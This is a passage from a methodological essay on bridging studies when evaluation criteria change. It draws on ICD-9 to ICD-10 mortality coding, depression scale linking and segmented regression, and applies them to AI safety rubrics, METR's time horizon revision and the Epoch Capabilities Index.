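**Choosing cases.** The sample has to include transcripts that the old version passed, because re-scoring only the ones it failed can't reveal verdicts that change from pass to fail. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the net change, but it may contain few borderline cases, which are the most likely to change. A laboratory can oversample borderline cases if it then weights the results by each group's share of the archive. Suppose it has 10,000 transcripts, including 1,000 that graders marked as borderline, and re-scores 500 borderline and 500 clear ones. If 60 of the borderline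 verdicts and 2 of the clear ones change, the unweighted rate is 6.2%. But these results suggest 120 changes among all 1,000 borderline transcripts and 36 among the 9,000 clear ones, so the estimate for the whole archive is about 1.6%.

**Blinding graders.** A grader who knows the old verdict may repeat it or look for reasons to differ. The laboratory should remove old verdicts and reasons from the records, and give an AI grader each transcript and rubric in a fresh session. Human graders should apply the two versions in random order, with a gap between them, because the checklist studies show how much order can matter. *Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*, a review of PTSD assessment, credits Hoge and colleagues with keeping the two scales separate, whereas most studies had added the new symptoms to the old scale.

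Grading the same transcripts twice under the old version is just as important. If the old grader's verdict changes on 40 of 1,000 transcripts the second time, most of the 60 differences in the invented example are probably noise. The laboratory could reduce this noise by grading each transcript several times under each version and taking the majority verdict.

**Changing one component at a time.** If the rubric and grading model both change, there are four combinations of old and new versions, as in the table for the two checklists. Running all four shows what each change does alone and whether its effect depends on the other. Three changed components give eight combinations, so the laboratory may prefer to introduce the changes one at a time. The effect measured for each change can then depend on the order.

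**Choosing the size.** The required size depends on how many verdicts will change and how strongly the changes lean in one direction. A standard formula for the McNemar test, which *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment* also uses, is

*n* = [1.96 √*p* + 0.84 √(*p* − *d*²)]² / *d*²

where *p* is the expected share of changed verdicts and *d* is the net change as a share of all transcripts. These values give the study an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the 5% significance level.

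| Ratio of changes in one direction to the other | Changed verdicts needed | Transcripts if 6% change | Transcripts if 1% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | About 30 | About 520 | About 3,100 |
| 2 to 1 | About 70 | About 1,200 | About 7,100 |
| 3 to 2 | About 200 | About 3,300 | About 19,600 |

A laboratory needs roughly the same number of changed verdicts however common they are, so it can plan for 70 and use a pilot to estimate how many transcripts that will take. The pilot shouldn't be too small. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models*, a comparison of AI systems on the same patients, used a pilot of 30 cases in which 11 verdicts differed. With so few cases, the true share of differing verdicts could be from about 20% to 55%.

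### METR's move from Time Horizon 1.0 to 1.1

METR is a nonprofit that evaluates how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own. Its main measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR runs each model several times on tasks of known or estimated length and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person *t* minutes, the predicted chance of success is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where *h* is the time horizon in minutes and β is the steepness of the curve.

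In January 2026, METR replaced version 1.0 with version 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, raising the total from 170 to 228. Only 102 tasks stayed unchanged. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had measured human times for only 5 of these and estimated the rest. METR also switched from its own harness, Vivaria, to Inspect.

METR tested the new harness separately. It ran five models on the old tasks under both harnesses, and three of them on the new tasks as well. The three models' time horizons, in minutes, were:

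| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks, old harness | 9.2 | 56 | 94 |
| Old tasks, new harness | 6.0 | 59 | 78 |
| New tasks, old harness | 6 | 56 | 116 |
| New tasks, new harness | 5 | 57 | 119 |

On the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under the old harness. On the new tasks, the harness made little difference for any of the three models. METR attributes most of the revision's effect to the tasks and to random variation between runs. This fits o3, whose horizon rose with the new tasks under either harness. The cause is less clear for GPT-4o, because either change alone would have lowered its horizon to about six minutes. Still, without testing the harness separately, METR could only have guessed at its share of the effect.

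METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models from version 1.0. These six show the pattern:

| Model | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

These models kept the same ranking, but their estimated horizons and the trend changed. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time of horizons fell from 165 days under version 1.0 to 131 days under version 1.1, so estimated yearly growth rose from a factor of 4.6 to a factor of 6.9. The two trends use slightly different sets of models, but the change also appears when the models are the same. Claude Opus 4.5 had 54 times the horizon of the March 2023 GPT-4 under version 1.0 and 91 times under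 version 1.1.

The new doubling time lies just inside the old one's confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. METR points out that this interval describes the variation expected with an entirely new set of tasks, but many tasks appear in both versions. Comparing the new estimate with the interval therefore makes the difference look more like chance than it is. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and considers the better suite worth a slight change in what it measures. Readers could easily miss this qualification. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, called the faster estimate of AI progress the most relevant news in the update.

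The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but this is weaker evidence of continuity than it seems because the new long-term trend reuses the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not re-run.

On 3 March 2026, METR also corrected an error in its statistics. METR explains that its curve-fitting code had penalised steep curves. This made every curve too shallow, which overstated the horizons of strong models and understated those of weak ones. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones, so it made the trend less steep, after version 1.1 had made it steeper. METR used stored results and did not have to rerun any models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page with its current estimates, lists the correction in a dated log and still displays version 1.0 beside version 1.1. But the version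 number did not change, so two figures labelled 1.1 for the same model can differ by up to a fifth.

Even without an error, the summary statistic can fall when the results improve. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the curve and moved its halfway point to longer tasks. A bridging study should therefore treat the formula that turns verdicts into a headline figure as a separate component.

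Outside analysts have found the trend in time horizons more robust than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how uncertain human times were treated and found that doubling times moved by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The new tasks in version 1.1 shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about 21%, so the choice of tasks may matter more to the trend than the choice of analysis. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives a reason for this. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models, so the improvement needed for a doubling depends on where it falls on the scale. Growth from 3 to 30 minutes takes much less improvement than growth from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

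Version 1.1 soon had too few difficult tasks, and by May 2026 METR warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. For example, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR researchers scored the designs. Blinding and repeat grading matter more for tasks like this than for code that a program can check.

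### Which old models to keep

Evaluators can rerun old models, whereas epidemiologists can't re-examine past patients, but METR reran fewer than half of the models it had previously tested. Some of the rest were no longer publicly available, some would have needed major changes to the harness (the software that connects a model to its tools), and others had been too far behind the best models of their day to affect the trend. METR ran two models, a version of GPT-4 and o1-preview, on the new tasks just before they were withdrawn, and had to use the old harness. Once a company withdraws a model, outside evaluators have only its old answers, much as epidemiologists have only past patients' records.

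Even when a model is available for retesting, its answers vary from run to run, like those of the people who answered the same question differently a few web pages later. So evaluators need to run the model several times under each version of the criteria and keep its settings fixed.

A laboratory can't keep every model ready to run, so it should choose reference models that are likely to reveal different effects:

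- **A weak model and a strong one.** Version 1.1 lowered METR's estimates for GPT-4 and raised them for GPT-5. If METR had re-run only Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which rose from 56 to 60 minutes, it would have seen almost no change.
- **A model close to each threshold.** Small shifts in scoring can reverse decisions there.
- **Models from several developers.** On the old tasks, the change of harness significantly affected two OpenAI models but none of the three Claude models.
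- **A model that often fails the safety test.** If a model helps with 1% of 500 harmful requests, only five transcripts can lose a flag. A version without safeguards, kept under restricted access, would provide many more.
- **A model with downloadable weights.** Its developer can't withdraw copies that evaluators already hold, though they still need to preserve compatible software.
- **The newest model at each revision.** It will be the link to the next version.

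Five or six models could cover all of these roles. Re-running them would take time, since METR says one evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. The developer can re-run its own models as long as it stores the weights, but an outside evaluator needs an agreement that gives it access after a model is withdrawn. Without one, the evaluator should start running the finished new tasks as soon as the developer announces a withdrawal date, even if the rest of the new version is unfinished.

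## Converting old figures into new units

A bridging study covers only cases scored twice. To compare new results with older ones, analysts have to convert the older totals, usually by multiplying them by a ratio from the bridging study. This works almost perfectly for American suicide deaths, but the ratio for Alzheimer's disease was out of date before the new edition came into use.

### The comparability ratio and the deaths of 1996

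The comparability ratio is the number of cases in a category under the new edition divided by the number under the old one, with both counts taken from the same records. Multiplying an earlier year's count by this ratio gives the adjusted figure for that year.

Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, calculated these ratios for the 1999 switch of US death statistics to ICD-10. They ran death certificates from 1996, which already had ICD-9 codes, through the ICD-10 version of the government's coding software. One program coded each condition on the certificate, and a second applied the ICD's rules to choose the underlying cause, the disease or injury that started the chain of events leading to death.

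The software rejected about a fifth of the certificates, more than 450,000. Some contained wording it did not recognise, and others mentioned causes that need human judgment, such as complications of surgery. Human coders finished only 13,703 of these in time for the report. The researchers also left out about 40,000 certificates whose cause of death was at first pending or wrong, because the software would have used the outdated entry. Most of these deaths were suicides, homicides or accidents. The study therefore covered 1,852,671 of the year's 2,314,690 deaths, or 80%.

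| Cause of death | ICD-9 count | ICD-10 count | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 18,422 | 18,352 | 0.9962 |
| Pneumonia | 71,804 | 49,954 | 0.6957 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 19,121 | 29,707 | 1.5536 |

The count of pneumonia deaths fell because the rule for choosing between causes changed. If a death certificate lists pneumonia and another condition that obviously led to it, coders must choose the other condition, and ICD-10 applies this rule to many more conditions than ICD-9 did. If a stroke patient catches pneumonia and dies, the death is now more likely to be attributed to the stroke.

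Recorded deaths from influenza and pneumonia fell 31%, from 91,871 in 1998 to 63,686 in 1999. Without an adjustment, the drop would have looked like a major medical advance. The ratio for the two diseases together was 0.6982, which converts the 1998 figure to 64,144. Compared with that figure, deaths fell by only 0.7%.

A category's rank can change even when its ratio is near 1. In 1996, suicide was the ninth most common cause of death under ICD-9 and the tenth under ICD-10. Its count hardly changed, but it dropped a place because Alzheimer's disease entered the list at number eight.

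The missing certificates affected the ratios slightly. Anderson and colleagues treated their records as a random sample, which gave the Alzheimer's ratio a 95% confidence interval of 1.540 to 1.568. The CDC's *Comparability ratio*, updated in September 2026, lists a final value of 1.5812, outside that interval. The final ratio for suicide, 1.0022, is also outside its original interval and shows a tiny increase where the original showed a tiny decrease. The intervals allowed for chance but not for the missing difficult cases. A laboratory would have the same problem if it calculated a ratio only from transcripts that its new grader could process.

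The ratio also depends on how coders and software apply the criteria. Anderson and colleagues found that software errors explained most of the decrease in bacterial sepsis of newborns, whose ratio was 0.9144, and some of the decrease in tuberculosis. Anyone who multiplied old figures by these ratios would have carried the errors into the converted figures. The ratio for motor vehicle accidents was 0.8527 because, under ICD-10, coders could no longer assume that a vehicle on a road was a motor vehicle. American officials then decided to keep that assumption, and the ratio rose to 0.9754.

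### Why the Alzheimer's ratio went out of date

ICD-9 required a definite diagnosis before a death counted as Alzheimer's disease. If the doctor wrote "Alzheimer's-type dementia", coders filed the death under presenile dementia, in the chapter on mental disorders. ICD-10 counts any mention of Alzheimer's as Alzheimer's disease, which is in the chapter on the nervous system. About 95% of the increase in the 1996 study came from deaths that coders had filed under presenile dementia, and nearly all deaths in that category moved.

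The ICD-10 count for any year is therefore close to the sum of the two ICD-9 counts. Anderson and colleagues give those counts for three years, which is enough to estimate how the ratio changed:

| | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease, ICD-9 | 21,397 | 22,475 | 22,725 |
| Presenile dementia, ICD-9 | 11,877 | 13,622 | 15,672 |
| Sum, roughly the ICD-10 count for Alzheimer's | 33,274 | 36,097 | 38,397 |
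| Sum divided by the ICD-9 count for Alzheimer's | 1.555 | 1.606 | 1.690 |

The ratio rose from about 1.55 to at least 1.69 in two years, although neither edition changed. Doctors were reporting Alzheimer's-type dementia more often, so the group that would move into the category grew faster than the group already in it. Anderson and colleagues thought the ratio for 1999 could be as high as 1.8 or 1.9.

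Multiplying the 1998 count by the 1996 ratio gives about 35,300 deaths, about 3,100 fewer than the sum in the table. An analyst who compared this figure with the first ICD-10 count, for 1999, would mistake the missing deaths for a sudden increase in the disease. The conversion would also understate the growth before the switch. The ICD-9 count for Alzheimer's disease rose by 6% from 1996 to 1998, and the converted count would rise by the same 6%, because every year is multiplied by the same ratio, whereas the sum in the table rose by 15%.

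A ratio is therefore valid only for the mix of cases used to measure it. The ratio for kidney failure had the same problem. Doctors reported about 1,900 more deaths from end-stage renal disease in 1999 than in 1996, and only ICD-10 counted these as kidney failure, so the ratio should have been about 1.4 instead of 1.29. One precaution is to measure the ratio as close to the switch as possible. Statistics Canada's *Comparability of ICD-10 and ICD-9 for Mortality Statistics in Canada* (2005) used deaths from 1999, the last year in which Canada relied on ICD-9.

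### The same mistake with two AI models

Suppose a laboratory's old rubric counts only full compliance with harmful requests. The new rubric also counts partial compliance, such as an answer that gives some of the steps in an attack. The laboratory has tested two models, A and B, on 1,000 requests each, but has scored only model A's answers under both rubrics.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
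| Full compliance (the old count) | 100 | 40 |
| Partial compliance | 20 | 60 |
| True count under the new rubric | 120 | 100 |
| Old count × 1.2 | 120 | 48 |

Model A's ratio is 120/100 = 1.2. Multiplying model B's old count by this ratio gives 48 failures, but the true number is 100. If the release limit is 5%, model B passes with a converted rate of 4.8%, although its real rate under the new rubric is 10%.

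Scoring both models and pooling the results would still give the wrong figure for each model. The pooled ratio is 220/140, or about 1.57, which gives 157 failures for A and 63 for B, and only their total is correct. The CDC cautions against a similar use of its ratios, because groups that differ in age, race or sex can have different mixes of causes of death.

A laboratory can check whether one ratio works for several models by calculating it separately for each. If the ratios all fall between 1.15 and 1.25, the ratio for another old model from the same family will probably be close. Here they are 1.2 and 2.5, so their average would be unreliable for converting another model's figure. The ratio could also change if a developer changes how it trains models to refuse. Training that turned full compliance into partial compliance would lower the old count but leave the new one the same.

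If the old graders had recorded partial compliance separately, the laboratory could add the two counts for each model. Without such records, it has three other options, each of which replaces the assumption of a constant ratio with other assumptions.

### Correcting a comparison between two groups

Researchers often want to compare two groups rather than estimate a total, such as whether workers exposed to a chemical die of kidney failure more often than other workers. They can measure this with the relative risk, which is the risk in the exposed group divided by the risk in the unexposed group. If exposure was higher in earlier decades, more of the exposed workers will have died while ICD-9 was in use, and the change of edition can look like an effect of the chemical.

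Richardson (2006), in *The impact on relative risk estimates of inconsistencies between ICD-9 and ICD-10*, worked out how large this bias can be. The calculation treats ICD-10 as the standard and uses two properties of ICD-9:

- **Sensitivity (Se)** is the share of ICD-10 cases that ICD-9 also counts.
- **Specificity (Sp)** is the share of ICD-10 non-cases that ICD-9 also leaves out.

If the true risk in a group is *r*, the risk measured under ICD-9 is

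*r′* = Se × *r* + (1 − Sp) × (1 − *r*)

The first term covers the true cases that ICD-9 finds, and the second covers the false ones it adds. When only a share *P* of a group's deaths have ICD-9 codes, Se becomes 1 − *P* + *P* × Se, and Sp changes in the same way. Richardson calls the ratio of the measured relative risk to the true one the coefficient of bias. An analyst who knows this coefficient can divide the measured relative risk by it to get the true one.

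Richardson took the sensitivities and specificities from a nearly complete version of the 1996 file, with 2,296,922 deaths. Of these, 20,597 were classified as Alzheimer's disease under both ICD-9 and ICD-10, 695 under ICD-9 only, and 13,070 under ICD-10 only. The sensitivity of ICD-9 was therefore 20,597 out of the 33,667 Alzheimer's deaths under ICD-10, or 0.612. It was 0.721 for kidney failure and 0.986 for lung cancer.

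When specificity is almost exactly 1, the coefficient of bias lies between the sensitivity (Se) and 1/Se. It reaches these limits if one group's deaths all have ICD-9 codes and the other's all have ICD-10 codes. For kidney failure the limits are 0.72 and 1.39, so a true relative risk of 2 could appear as a value from about 1.4 to 2.8. If both groups have the same share of ICD-9 codes, the bias almost disappears. For lung cancer the bias is negligible whatever the mix of codes.

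The shortcut can fail even when specificity seems high. For pneumonia, ICD-9 had a sensitivity of 0.974 and a specificity of 0.988. But pneumonia is the underlying cause of only about 2.5% of deaths, so misclassifying about 1.2% of the other deaths added 26,615 false cases to a true total of 57,172. A group coded entirely under ICD-9 would have appeared to have 44% more pneumonia deaths than an identical group coded under ICD-10. Harmful answers from AI models are often rarer than pneumonia deaths, so laboratories should use the full formula.

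The method suits a laboratory that wants to know whether a new training technique makes models safer. Suppose it tested all the models trained the old way under an old rubric, and all those trained the new way under a new rubric. The old rubric catches 60% of the failures that the new one counts and adds no false ones. If the new technique halves the failure rate, the ratio of the new measured rate to the old one will be 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83, and the laboratory will conclude that the technique barely helps. Multiplying that ratio by 0.6 gives the true ratio, 0.5.

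This correction works only if the old rubric is equally sensitive for every model being corrected. That isn't true of the two models above, since the old rubric catches 100 of model A's 120 failures but only 40 of model B's 100. Richardson recommends the formulas mainly for judging whether a bias could matter. Where the editions agree poorly on a cause of death, the advice is to recode the old certificates.

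### Estimating the jump from the series itself

Some countries changed editions without coding any deaths twice. The Netherlands, for example, adopted ICD-10 in 1996 and had no bridging study. van der Stegen, Koren and colleagues (2014), in *A Novel Time Series Approach to Bridge Coding Changes*, estimated the effect from the yearly figures alone. They divided all deaths into 17 groups and described each group's share of deaths in a given year as

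share = smooth trend + yearly fluctuation + jump

where the jump is zero before the switch and constant after it. Like segmented regression, which fits separate trends before and after a known date, the method attributes a sudden shift at the switch to whatever changed at that time.

Their main addition was the constraint that the jumps must add up to zero, because a new edition moves deaths between groups without changing the total. Suppose that separate estimates for three groups are +3, −1 and −1 percentage points, which add up to +1. A joint estimate adjusts all three until they add up to zero, and it adjusts the least certain ones most. When the researchers dropped the constraint, their method added 516 deaths to the total for the Netherlands and 1,153 to the total for Italy.

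Thirteen of the 17 groups in Italy had statistically significant jumps, as did 7 in Canada and 3 in the Netherlands. In Canada, the share of deaths from respiratory diseases fell by 2.2 percentage points, a new-to-old ratio of 0.78. The share from diseases of the nervous system rose by 1.3 points, a ratio of 1.43.

Canada and Italy had also coded some deaths twice, so the time-series ratios could be checked against ratios from double coding. The two methods usually agreed on whether a group had grown or shrunk, but the time-series ratio was further from 1 in 12 of the 16 groups compared for Canada and in 11 groups for Italy. The researchers considered the agreement on direction a validation of their method. It is weaker support for the size of the jumps, and it isn't clear which method was more accurate. Both countries had left records out of their double coding, probably the hardest ones,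 and the Italian series had only three usable years of data after the switch.

The method assumes that nothing else changed abruptly in the same year. If a new treatment had cut respiratory deaths in Canada in 2000, the estimated effect of the coding change would have included that improvement. The method also needs many years of data from before and after the switch, and van der Stegen and colleagues consider its results valid for only a few years around it. The results show how much each group grew or shrank, but not which groups the deaths came from.

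These requirements rule out the method for most comparisons of AI models. In a series with one point per model, each release may bring a real jump, so there is no smooth trend to continue. A weekly series from a deployed service would be more suitable. If a laboratory sorts every conversation into exactly one category, including "harmless", the shares add up to 100%, so the jumps must cancel out. The jumps don't have to cancel out if a conversation can belong to several categories. The laboratory should also avoid updating the model in the week it changes the criteria.

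### Linking depression questionnaires

The third option applies when two tests use different questions to measure the same thing. This is a common problem in depression research, which uses many questionnaires. The PHQ-9 has nine questions about the previous two weeks and a total score from 0 to 27. The PROMIS depression bank has 28 questions about the previous seven days, and its scores are scaled so that the general population has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. So a PHQ-9 score of 12 has no obvious PROMIS equivalent.

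Item response models convert such scores by estimating how severe a depression each question detects. In the simplest version, the chance that a person says yes to a question is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is how depressed the person is, *b* is the severity at which half of people say yes, and *a* is how sharply the question separates people near that level. A question about crying would typically have a lower *b* than one about suicide.

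Unless the two questionnaires are linked, researchers can't tell whether one group scored higher because its members were more depressed or because its questions were more sensitive. *Approaches to protocol standardization and data harmonization in the ECHO-wide cohort study* describes how researchers look for questions that appear in several questionnaires. The shared questions define a common scale, and the researchers then place the remaining questions on it. Researchers can also link two questionnaires by giving both to the same people. Once the questionnaires are linked, anyone who has answered either one can get a score on the common scale.

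*The importance of transdiagnostic symptom level assessment to understanding prognosis* combined six treatment trials. Five had measured depression with the Beck Depression Inventory and one with the PHQ-9, so the researchers converted all the results to PROMIS scores. As a check, they repeated the analysis with the original Beck scores.

In an invented example of the link for AI models, the old and new versions of a safety test each have 100 harmful requests, 50 of which appear in both.

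| | Failures on the 50 shared requests | Failures on the other 50 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C, old version | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Model D, new version | 10 | 20 | 30 |

Models C and D may be about equally safe, since they failed equally often on the shared requests. Model D's total is much worse, probably because the new requests are harder to refuse.

That conclusion depends on the shared requests working the same way for both models. If they had leaked and model D's developer had trained it to refuse them, D's ten failures would make it look safer than it is. Psychologists test for this problem by checking whether people from different groups who have the same level of depression answer a question differently. In *Can a linking crosswalk table be applied to a different population?*, five of 23 PROMIS questions worked differently in a new group of participants than in the general population.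 The researchers removed these five and used the other 18.

Zhao, Chan and Lo (2017), in *Comparing five depression measures in depressed Chinese patients using item response theory*, list other assumptions to check:

- All the questions should measure one underlying quantity, and after allowing for it, the answers to one question shouldn't predict the answers to another.
- The tests should measure the same thing.
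- It shouldn't matter to a person which test they take.
- The link should be the same for different subgroups.

Depression questionnaires meet these conditions only approximately. PROMIS covers emotions and thoughts, whereas the PHQ-9 also covers sleep, appetite and tiredness. Someone with a painful physical illness could therefore score higher on the PHQ-9 than the conversion predicts. A single safety scale would have a similar problem if some models refused weapons requests but helped with fraud, and others did the reverse.

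### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The largest current application of this method to AI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI uses to compare models that were given different tests. The index measures what models can do rather than how safe they are, but it involves the same problem of changing tests, on a large scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the approach, and according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index now covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models.

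In this index, a whole benchmark plays the part of a question and an AI model plays the part of a person. The link comes from models that have taken several benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, show what the slope does:

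| Capability of the model | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model known only to have scored 59% on WeirdML would have an estimated capability of about 150 and an expected score of 72% on ARC-AGI. No single ratio could convert scores between the two tests, because weak models score lower on ARC-AGI than on WeirdML, while strong models score higher.

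The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, since scores near the extremes are weak evidence of how capable a model is. The results are still imprecise. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's o1-mini at 136.6, with a 90% interval from 133.0 to 138.0. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the interval spans more than four months of progress.

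In June 2026, Epoch AI also revised one of its own tests, releasing version 2 of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. The index treats the two versions as separate benchmarks, each with its own difficulty and slope. In version 1, 43% of the main set of problems had errors, so the index rescales scores on that set so that the highest possible score, 57%, counts as 100%. A score of 30% becomes 30/57, or about 53%. This assumes that models earned no points on faulty problems, which would be wrong for a model that happened to give the answer key's incorrect answer.

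If a model has taken both versions, the calculation uses only its version 2 score, so the two versions are linked only through other benchmarks. This avoids counting nearly the same test twice, but it leaves out the most direct evidence of how the correction changed scores. A laboratory that wants to convert results between two versions of a safety test should use the models that took both.

Epoch AI estimates all the values together, so adding new results can slightly change an old model's score even if nobody has retested it. Anyone quoting a score should give the date they looked it up, and should compare only scores from the same date.

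The index also combines different abilities into one number. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reported in May 2026 that Anthropic's Claude models did better on software engineering than their general scores predicted, and worse on mathematics. The advantage in software engineering remained in recent models, but the gap in mathematics may be narrowing. Using a Claude model's software results to estimate its mathematics results would therefore tend to produce estimates that are too high. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Using these reduces the problem but requires enough results in each field.

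### When to publish two separate series

If the old records are complete and the laboratory has the resources to grade them again, it has no reason to convert anything. Otherwise, it should check whether the uncertainty in the conversion could change the conclusion by converting the old figure twice, with the lowest and the highest ratio found in any comparable model. For model B, ratios of 1.2 and 2.5 give 48 and 100 failures in 1,000 requests. These are on opposite sides of a 5% limit, so the laboratory shouldn't publish a converted figure. If the limit were 15%, both would be below it, and the laboratory could publish the range.

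Small categories are another reason to withhold a ratio. Anderson and colleagues generally did so if fewer than 20 deaths fell in a category under either edition, or if their file contained less than half of the year's deaths from that cause. They also withheld a ratio if errors had put many deaths in the wrong category. Under the first rule, a laboratory would withhold the ratio for a model that failed on 5 of 500 requests.

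Conversion also makes little sense when a category has almost disappeared or changed its meaning. In the 1996 sample, 144 infant deaths were attributed to infectious diarrhoea under ICD-9 and none under ICD-10. Multiplying earlier figures by zero would erase all earlier infant deaths from the disease. Infant deaths attributed to birth trauma fell from 113 to 5. Anderson and colleagues published these two results despite the small numbers, to show how drastic the changes were.

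Tests must overlap enough for their scores to be placed on a common scale. A third-party summary titled *Epoch AI* describes an internal version of the index at Anthropic, which adds many private benchmarks to Epoch AI's public data. Both versions use the same method, but their results have too little in common to compare directly.

If a laboratory decides not to convert its old figures, it should end the old series and start a new one, with a visible gap between them in any chart. It should print both results for every model scored under both versions, as METR does for its time horizons. Readers can then see the size of the break without mistaking it for a correction that applies to every model. The laboratory should also calculate growth rates within each series, not across the break.

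Starting a new series shortens the record. The new series may need several model releases before it shows a trend, and people who want a longer record will be tempted to join it to the old series themselves. Re-running a few old models under the new version would start the new series earlier without any conversion.

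## Telling a real trend from an artefact of the revision

Readers can take a gap in a chart as a sign not to compare the figures on either side of it, but they can't tell from the gap whether the underlying problem got worse. If nobody has scored the same cases under both editions of the criteria, analysts have to look for the answer in the series itself and in other evidence from around the date of the change.

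### Segmented regression

Segmented regression fits one straight line to the figures before a known date and another to the figures after it. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, teach the method by estimating how Italy's 2005 ban on smoking in public places affected hospital admissions for acute heart disease. An analyst can treat a new edition of a manual in the same way as a new law. The formula is

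*Y* = β₀ + β₁*T* + β₂*X* + β₃(*T* − *T*₀)*X*

*Y* is the figure at time *T*, and *T*₀ is the time of the change. *X* is 0 before the change and 1 from then on, so the last two terms affect only the later figures.

- β₀ is the level at the start of the series.
- β₁ is the slope before the change.
- β₂ is the jump at the change.
- β₃ is the change of slope.

Suppose a laboratory counts harmful answers per 1,000 conversations each month and adopts a new rubric in month 6. The count rises by one a month, from 20 in month 0 to 25 in month 5. It is 36 in month 6 and then rises by three a month, to 51 in month 11. The old trend would have reached 26 in month 6, so the jump is 10. The slope increases by 2, from 1 to 3. For month 11, the formula gives 20 + 11 + 10 + 2 × 5 = 51, which is 20 more than the old trend predicts. Half of that excess comes from the jump and half from the steeper slope.

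The 2016 tutorial printed the last term without the bracket, as β₃*TX*, and Lopez Bernal and colleagues corrected it in a *Corrigendum* (2020). With the original formula, β₂ in this example would be −2, the distance between the two lines at month 0. An analyst who read it as the jump would report a small fall.

Real figures scatter around the lines, so a program looks for the coefficients that fit best. The analyst also has to allow for seasons and for neighbouring months tending to resemble each other. Several methods do this, and the choice between them can change the conclusion. Turner, Karahalios and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies*, analysed 190 published series with six methods. Depending on the pair, two methods disagreed about statistical significance in 4% to 25% of cases. Turner and colleagues advise choosing the method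 in advance.

An interrupted time series model needs at least two points on each side of the change, and published rules of thumb recommend six, eight or twelve. In simulations, van Leeuwen, Lugtig and Feskens (2024), in *The performance of interrupted time series designs*, found that larger samples mainly help to detect a jump, while detecting a change of slope requires more points in time. They also analysed the mathematics scores of 42,633 Dutch pupils before and after the pandemic school closures. When they added a term for a curved trend, the estimated change of slope went from −7 to +25, because even thousands of pupils couldn't make up for having only a few test dates. AI evaluations that cover only a few model releases will have the same problem, even with thousands of transcripts.

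### Mental health records in October 2015

The coefficients show when a series changed, but not why. The American switch to ICD-10-CM on 1 October 2015 is a good test case because it was sudden. Ellis, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems*, found that 99.8% of that month's diagnoses in a large insurance database used the new codes. The nation's health can't have changed much overnight, so a large step in a series on that date probably comes from the change in coding.

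*Impact of ICD-10-CM Transition on Mental Health Diagnoses Recording* (Stewart, Lu and colleagues, 2019) compared monthly rates of eight groups of diagnoses for a year before and a year after the switch, in ten health systems with more than eight million members. Seven groups showed no marked jump or drop at the switch. For example, anxiety and eating disorders rose slowly throughout the two years, and depression fell slowly. The exception was psychosis other than schizophrenia, which fell from 48 to 33 per 100,000 members. The rate fell in all ten systems, by about 30% to about 60%, and it fell most among people aged 65 or older.

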